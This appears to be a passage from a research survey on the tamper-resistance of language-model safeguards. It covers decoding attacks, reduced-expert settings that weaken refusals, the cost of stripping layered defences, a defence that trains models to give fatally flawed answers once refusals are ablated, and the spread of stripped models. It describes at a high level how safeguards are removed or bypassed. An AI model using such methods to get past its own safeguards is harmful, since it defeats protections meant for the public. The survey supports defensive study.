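Anyone who downloads a model can switch off all these protections by using ordinary decoding, the default in most software. Doing so may even benefit the user. Removing SafeBeam cuts the computation needed for the same answer to a twentieth or less, and removing contrastive decoding cuts it to about half and improves the answers.

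A user who controls the decoder can also use it against the model's other safeguards. Huang and colleagues used their search to push a safety-trained model towards harmful answers, and the search overcame the safety training in all four examples they tried. They conclude that any safety added by fine-tuning is only a "cloak" that someone with full access to the scores can remove.

A hosted provider runs the decoder itself, so it can keep these safeguards, but it pays for the extra computation on every answer, including the harmless ones. Giving customers some control over token scores can weaken the protection. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no provider gave full access, but warned that even letting customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens can be exploited. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) notes that some hosted models do expose their scores.

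### Training for a hostile decoder

A developer that can't control the decoder can at least train the model with decoding attacks in mind. Attacks on the scores typically force a compliant opening and suppress the words that models use to refuse. Rachidy and colleagues therefore trained models to give a safe answer that doesn't depend on refusing. When asked how to steal from a museum, for example, the model explains how museums protect their collections.

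They started with 100 harmful requests and 34 compliant openings, and made a pair of answers for each of the 3,400 combinations. Both answers begin with the same compliant words, but one continues safely and the other harmfully. Training then minimises

−log σ(β × [log *P*(safe answer) − log *P*(harmful answer)]) − λ × log *P*(safe answer)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and λ are fixed settings. The first term shrinks as the safe answer becomes more probable than the harmful one. The second rewards the model for making the safe answer probable in its own right, which helps to keep its writing fluent.

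The table shows how often an attack on the scores succeeded on 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 94.7% | 13.1% |

For Llama 2, Rachidy and colleagues also tried the earlier method of training on answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. The attack still succeeded 59.4% of the time, presumably because an attacker who keeps suppressing refusals can suppress a late one too. The results also depend heavily on the training method. When they trained the Llama 3.2 model on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, a more common method, the attack success rate was still 72.6%.

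The training took just over three hours on one chip for Llama 3.2 and barely changed any model's results on four short tests of general ability. When nobody tampered with the scores used in decoding, the models still openly refused most harmful requests, although Llama 3.2's refusal rate fell from 95.8% to 85.6%. Some users may therefore get an answer to a different question without being told that the model declined theirs.

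This protection is in the weights, so switching to another decoder doesn't remove it. But it is a form of post-training, so an attacker may be able to remove it with harmful fine-tuning. The attack in the test also closely resembled the training examples, which had forced compliant openings, so the results are weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who studies the defence and looks for a way around deflection.

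### A faster setting that weakens refusals

Whoever runs a model can also weaken its safety by accident. Many recent open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain dozens of small subnetworks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, typically four to eight. Operators can make the model faster by using fewer experts per token. This setting acts before the model produces its scores, so it isn't strictly part of decoding, but the same person controls both.

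*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested a commonly recommended setting that keeps about two-thirds of the selected experts. On the six models timed, the setting made generation 15% to 28% faster when the computer handled eight requests at once. The paper also tested seven models on 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. The setting significantly raised the attack success rate on three of them. The last column shows the effect of the paper's fix.

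| Model | All selected experts | About two-thirds | Two-thirds, but all at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% | 46.0% |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% | 44.2% |

An operator who checked only general ability would probably have missed this, because scores on a broad knowledge exam fell by less than two points. Lower ability doesn't explain the change, because a compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet complied with fewer harmful requests than the original.

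The effect varied widely across the seven models. Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer, and two others showed no significant change. Without the jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE complied about as often as before. When human raters counted only clearly harmful answers, its rise with the jailbreak was 13.6 points instead of 18.4, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's was only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. But cutting more experts made the effect worse, and OLMoE's compliance rate rose by 36 points with half its experts.

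When Qwen1.5-MoE used fewer experts, 101 of its answers became harmful, and 92 of those already differed from the original answers at the first token. Using fewer experts had shifted the model's internal activity along the refusal direction, towards the pattern for harmless requests. Moving the activity back eliminated 97% of the increase in harmful answers that came from the first token.

The proposed fix, SafeStart, uses all the selected experts while the model reads the prompt and writes the first eight tokens, and fewer after that. It kept at least 85% of the speed gain from using fewer experts when handling 8 or 32 requests at once. On 889 new requests, using fewer experts throughout raised the attack success rate by 5.8 to 21.4 points, while SafeStart limited the rise to between 0.6 and 2.6 points.

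SafeStart works less well against jailbreaks that dictate the opening words or put the harmful task later in the answer, because the model may then decide whether to comply after the eighth token. One such jailbreak raised the attack success rate on the model Ling-lite by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 points without it.

Using fewer experts sometimes gives the operator little extra speed. With 128 requests at once, four of the six models ran at most 5% faster. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues recommend testing refusals before changing the setting. Running the test on 1,416 requests takes minutes on a single graphics card.

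## Do several layers together cost more to remove than one?

A developer can filter facts out of a model's training data, train the model to refuse, give it a system prompt and restrict its decoding. The effort needed to get past all four layers depends on how many of them each attack undoes and whether the attacker can go around some of them, so it may not equal the sum of the effort needed for each layer alone.

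Suppose a model lacks certain facts about a subject and also refuses to discuss it. Restoring the facts by fine-tuning costs $150, and removing the refusals costs $5 (both figures are invented). An attacker who wants to do both pays $155 if they are separate jobs.

However, the fine-tuning that restores the facts might also stop the model from refusing. The attacker would then pay $150 for a single operation, and the refusal training would add nothing to the cost.

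The attacker may also have a cheaper way to supply the facts. If they can collect the right documents for $20 and put them in the prompt, they only need to spend another $5 on removing the refusals, and the total falls to $25. The attacker's cost is that of the cheapest route, so making the filter ten times as expensive to undo wouldn't raise it.

One formula covers all three cases:

total cost = lowest sum of operation costs on any route that works

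If one operation defeats several layers, its cost is counted only once. A new safeguard therefore raises the total only if it makes the cheapest route more expensive, and only until another route becomes cheaper. If the developer added $500 to the $25 cost of using documents in the prompt, the attacker would go back to fine-tuning for $150, so the safeguard would raise the total by only $125.

### Filtering with circuit breaking

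*Deep Ignorance* tested two layers together by taking models pretrained on filtered data and applying circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful content. A filtered model can still use the biology left out of its training data if the prompt supplies it, but circuit breaking makes that biology hard to use wherever it comes from. Models with both safeguards no longer answered questions correctly when the prompt included a text containing the answer.

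The combination also helped against a few-shot attack, which puts examples of answered questions in the prompt and needs no access to the weights. Filtering alone resisted this attack less well than circuit breaking alone, but the two together resisted it well. In another test, the researchers altered the models' internal activity so that they answered a set of practice questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well on filtered models when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden, so the change may have taught the models how to do well on multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models more resistant to this attack.

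In these tests the attacker had to get past both safeguards, as in the $155 example. Fine-tuning was more like the $150 example. Circuit breaking gave the filtered models little or no extra resistance to it, presumably because the training that teaches the facts also undoes the scrambling. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and knowledge supplied in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* reports these results as exam scores, which don't show how much more an attacker would have to spend.

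Glarou and Jaggi measured the extra training for two combinations. Unlearning after pretraining increased the fine-tuning that a filtered model needed by about half, while suppression during pretraining multiplied it by 20. A developer who tested the models only before any attack would have chosen the unlearned one, which was far easier to restore. At about 1 billion weights, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 4.69 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with 4.09 higher for the model that had suppression during pretraining.

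The size of the advantage also depends on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned for longer and measured loss on medical questions instead of medical papers, the suppressed model's loss matched that of a model trained by filtering individual tokens.

They also tried suppression without filtering on their smallest model. Suppression helped on its own, but combining it with filtering gave more protection for the same loss of general ability, probably because without a filter, ordinary training keeps teaching the medical knowledge that the suppression steps are meant to remove. So two safeguards can reinforce each other even within one layer. They also seemed to do so when Agnihotri and colleagues suppressed refusal in models with different mixtures of safety pretraining, although that test was weak.

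### A second defence behind refusal

Most safeguards try to stop an attacker from getting an answer. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals and tries to make the answers unreliable. The defended model refuses harmful requests as usual. Once the refusals are removed, it answers fluently, but many of the answers contain an error that makes the procedure fail. The attacker then has to spend resources finding out which answers work.

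The method trains the model in two states at once. In one, the training program simulates direction ablation and trains the model to give hazardous answers with one false critical detail. In the other, the model is intact, and the program trains it to keep refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones as before. In a second stage, the program applies direction ablation to the current model, collects its answers and uses a judge model to sort them. It then trains the ablated state to prefer the answers that would fail. This second stage can run for up to eight rounds.

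Russinovich first tested the idea with a harmless marker phrase. After training under simulated ablation, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers when intact and 99.98% when ablated. After ordinary training on the same phrase, the rates were 78% when intact and 0.14% when ablated. The state a model is in when it learns a behaviour can therefore determine whether the behaviour later appears in the intact or the ablated model.

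The main tests covered chemical and biological hazards in eight models. Seven met the targets Russinovich had set in advance. After ablation, between 51% and 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%, compared with 14% without the defence.

The table shows results for four of the other models, all with their refusals removed. For the last column, an attacker sampled 64 answers to each request and combined them into one procedure.

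| Model | Fatal flaws without the defence | Fatal flaws with it | Requests for which 64 answers gave a working procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | No valid test |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

Repeated sampling defeats the defence when correct details recur across the answers and false ones vary. On Qwen3.5-27B, the attacker could tell from the agreement among answers which procedures to trust, and accepted 13 of 24, all of them correct. Qwen3-14B often repeated the same false detail, so agreement was unreliable. In a larger test of 74 requests, the attacker accepted 15 procedures, ten of which were wrong.

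The usual measures of harm don't detect these errors. On one set of 50 requests, the stripped Qwen3-14B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it, so an evaluator who relied on the score would conclude that the defence had done almost nothing. But among the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% of the defended model's answers had a fatal flaw, compared with 38% of the undefended model's.

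A language model judged whether the answers had fatal flaws. An expert in chemical and biological weapons reviewed a sample and agreed with 86% of the model's verdicts that an answer was fatally flawed, but also found flaws in many answers the model had passed. Adjusting for the expert's judgements roughly halves the estimated benefit of the defence.

### The price of checking

Some of the attacker's costs now recur with every request. If each answer works or fails independently,

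cost per working answer = (cost of producing an answer + cost of checking it) / share of answers that work

Suppose that checking an answer costs $500 and producing one costs almost nothing. A working answer then costs about $625 if four answers in five work, and $5,000 if one in ten does. Once someone publishes the stripped model, other users don't have to pay to strip it again, but they still have to pay to check its answers, unless someone publishes an answer they have already checked.

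The formula assumes the model will eventually get the answer right, but Qwen3-14B failed to give 20 of 100 critical details correctly in any of 64 answers, so checking those answers could not have recovered them. An attacker who drew 64 answers and couldn't check any details got a procedure that was both correct and recognisably reliable for 4% of requests. This rose to 16% when the attacker could check half the details and 42% when they could check all of them. Having another language model choose the best of four answers worked no more than 18% of the time.

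But some attacks avoid these problems. A bypass leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't trigger the false answers. When Russinovich used prompts to get past the refusals of the defended Qwen3-14B, 18.6% of the answers had a fatal flaw, about the same as for the original model. The defence therefore doesn't make an attack harder if a suitable prompt already works. It also fails if an undefended copy of the same model is public, so it is only useful for a new model.

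An attacker with outside information can also repair the model. Further training on unchecked hazardous material from another source reduced the stripped model's rate of fatal flaws from 83% to 30%, compared with 20% for a stripped model that never had the defence. The repaired model still stated only 38% of the critical details correctly, against 53% for the undefended one. This shortfall was mainly due to the quality of the new material, because an undefended model given the same training also ended at 38%. Someone with good enough material could repair the model once and publish it, so the effort would again be needed only once instead of repeatedly.

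Attackers without such information did worse. One attack retrained the model to comply and rewarded it for answers that looked helpful, without checking whether they were true. More than half of the model's answers then had fatal flaws. Training on correct but harmless examples reduced fatal flaws by making the answers vaguer, but the share of correct critical details hardly changed.

### Risks to honest users

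10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 programs that use or recommend stripped models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and found that the rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A novelist or security researcher who downloaded a stripped copy of a defended model might get confident falsehoods without knowing that the developer had trained the model to produce them.

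A wrong procedure can also be more dangerous than a correct one. In a sample of 448 outputs, a review flagged 6.9% of the defended model's outputs as potentially increasing the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the answers that undefended models had got wrong on their own. Russinovich acknowledges that the method can't yet ensure that its false answers are safe.

The errors can also spread to harmless subjects. Russinovich tested seven of the models on ordinary laboratory protocols. On average, the defence lowered the share of correct answers by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points in intact models and 2.9 points in stripped ones. The largest drop was 9.8 points, in the stripped gpt-oss-20b. Even with its refusals intact, that model gave a specific wrong answer about 5 points more often than it did without the defence, so the defence would also affect people who never modified the model.

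Russinovich hasn't released any of the defended models, and writes that a release would need a notice warning that modified copies may give false answers. People who download a modified copy from someone else might not see that notice. The same training method could also let a malicious developer hide misleading behaviour in a model.

### The layers compared

The next table gives the lowest measured cost of removing each layer. For hosted models, the figures are for bypassing the layer, because most users can't remove it. A dagger (†) marks figures that can't be converted to a common unit.

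| Model | Safety layer | Lowest measured cost | Unit | Who can pay it | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Pretraining: missing facts | 6 × 10^14 (1 billion weights, predicting medical papers); 1.3 × 10^19 (6.9 billion weights, biology exam) | Operations | Anyone with suitable text and a rented chip | Refusals, unless the same training weakens them |
| Open-weight | Pretraining: safe behaviour | About 10^17 (filtered data only) | Operations | Anyone with harmful examples and a chip | Missing facts |
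| Open-weight | Post-training: refusals | Minutes† | Time on consumer hardware | Anyone with the weights | Missing facts; false answers, if trained in |
| Open-weight | Post-training: false answers | 64 per request, successful for 62.5% of requests† | Answers | Anyone with a stripped copy | False answers to the other requests |
| Open-weight | Prompt text | None | Any | Whoever runs the model | Both layers in the weights |
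| Open-weight | Decoding | None, and computation falls | Any | Whoever runs the model | Both layers in the weights |
| Hosted | Pretraining: missing facts | No figure | | Customers who can fine-tune | Refusals, prompt, decoding and filters |
| Hosted | Post-training: refusals | $58 for a reusable bypass† | Dollars | Any paying user | Everything, once the provider blocks the bypass |
| Hosted | Prompt text | 33 attempts per task, with 36% of tasks broken† | Attempts | Any user | Refusals and filters |
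| Hosted | Decoding | No figure | | Only the provider | All other layers |

Maiwald and colleagues describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, needing orders of magnitude more fine-tuning to undo than safeguards added after pretraining. The first row combines two results for filtering, Glarou and Jaggi's for medical papers and the exam-based test in *Deep Ignorance*, in which the model may not have recovered all the knowledge. Their figures differ by a factor of about 20,000, and they come from models of different sizes, filters for different subjects and different tests of recovery. A comparison between filtering and another safeguard therefore means little unless researchers use similar models and the same test for both.

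Operations convert to money fairly easily, and at the chip speed and rental price used earlier, 10^17 of them cost about $1.25. Russinovich describes direction ablation as removing refusals in "minutes", which can't be converted without knowing the hardware and how fully the attack used it. The figure of 64 answers leaves out the work of comparing them. The $58 figure is for Grok 4.5 and reflects the provider's whole system rather than refusal training alone. In the test with 33 attempts, people were trying to break a model's rules for a bounty, so most of what they spent was time.

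Even if the table's entries were all in dollars, their sum wouldn't be the cost of defeating all of one model's protections. The figures come from different models and cover different kinds of harm, and one fine-tuning run may remove the protections in the first three open-weight rows together.

Customers can remove refusals from some hosted models through the provider's own fine-tuning service. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, reports doing this to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google despite the companies' moderation systems. As Hossain and colleagues point out, the provider can still apply defences during the customer's training or repair the model afterwards, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

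### How stripped models spread

The table's open-weight figures apply to someone who strips a model themselves, but most people who use a stripped model don't do that work. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 stripped models on one hosting platform, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. If someone spent $150 restoring filtered knowledge and published a model that was downloaded that often, the cost would be about one cent per download. If they spent $200,000 on a dataset, as much as WMDP's makers spent on their datasets and exams, it would be about $13 per download.

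The average overstates how often a typical stripped model is downloaded, because a few are extremely popular. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million downloads. Download counts can also exceed the number of users, since one user or program may fetch the same model many times. But an attacker can choose a popular stripped model rather than a typical one.

Removing a model's safeguards has also become easier. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that this used to take time and deep expertise, but that this changed within a few months. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes software that does it. 10a Labs measured the effect of one such program, which was released in late 2025 and reduced the work to a single command. People published about 89 newly stripped models a month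 before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original stripped models on one platform and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Other people make most of the copies so that the models can run on ordinary computers, and three accounts made just over half of all the copies. The copies sit in different accounts and sometimes on different platforms, and they stay available when a platform takes down the original.

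The number of programs using stripped models began to grow quickly in mid-2025, before the surge in newly stripped models. 10a Labs links this growth to easier installation. If that is right, the difficulty of installing stripped models limited their use more than the difficulty of stripping them, and a safeguard that made stripping somewhat harder would have made little difference to most users.

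Size still offers some protection. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights made up 41% of the collection, presumably because they run on home computers. A stripped copy of a model with trillions of weights would be just as free to download, but few people have the hardware to run it. Someone who did could sell access to others, which weakens the protection.

### What the November 2026 framework recommends

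Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. They ask developers to judge a model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of its weights, rather than by how it behaves on release. They also recommend a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because developers lose control of open-weight models after release.

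The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from stripped or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating it |
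| Red | The model crosses a limit for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone release |

The condition for the green zone fits the evidence on how much effort removal takes. If refusals can be removed in minutes and copies circulate freely, a developer can't rely on refusals to make an otherwise dangerous model safe to publish. Gaps in the model's knowledge can offer more protection, but only if an attacker can't easily fill them.

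Tse and colleagues recommend choosing a model's zone by an overall judgement of its capabilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could withstand the harm. They set no threshold for removal cost that would move a model from one zone to another. They also want developers to report the wide uncertainty about whether safety training will survive. Leaving out a threshold is reasonable given how little the measured costs have in common, but it means two developers could put the same model in different zones.

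Under the framework, a release is also judged by what it would add to the tools people can already get. A model that only matches what is cheaply available elsewhere adds little risk, for the same reason that a safeguard can't make an attacker spend more than a substitute costs. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and advise developers to review the total periodically.

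They recommend several layers of defence rather than filtered data alone. They also think add-on programs that screen requests and answers are useful. These programs don't make a determined attacker's job harder, but they can prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on.

After a model is released, the framework relies largely on the platforms that distribute it, which could check who their customers are and monitor use. The copies that 10a Labs found make this difficult, because a platform has to find them all and can't control those on other platforms or on people's own computers. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, so Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures by platforms and others.
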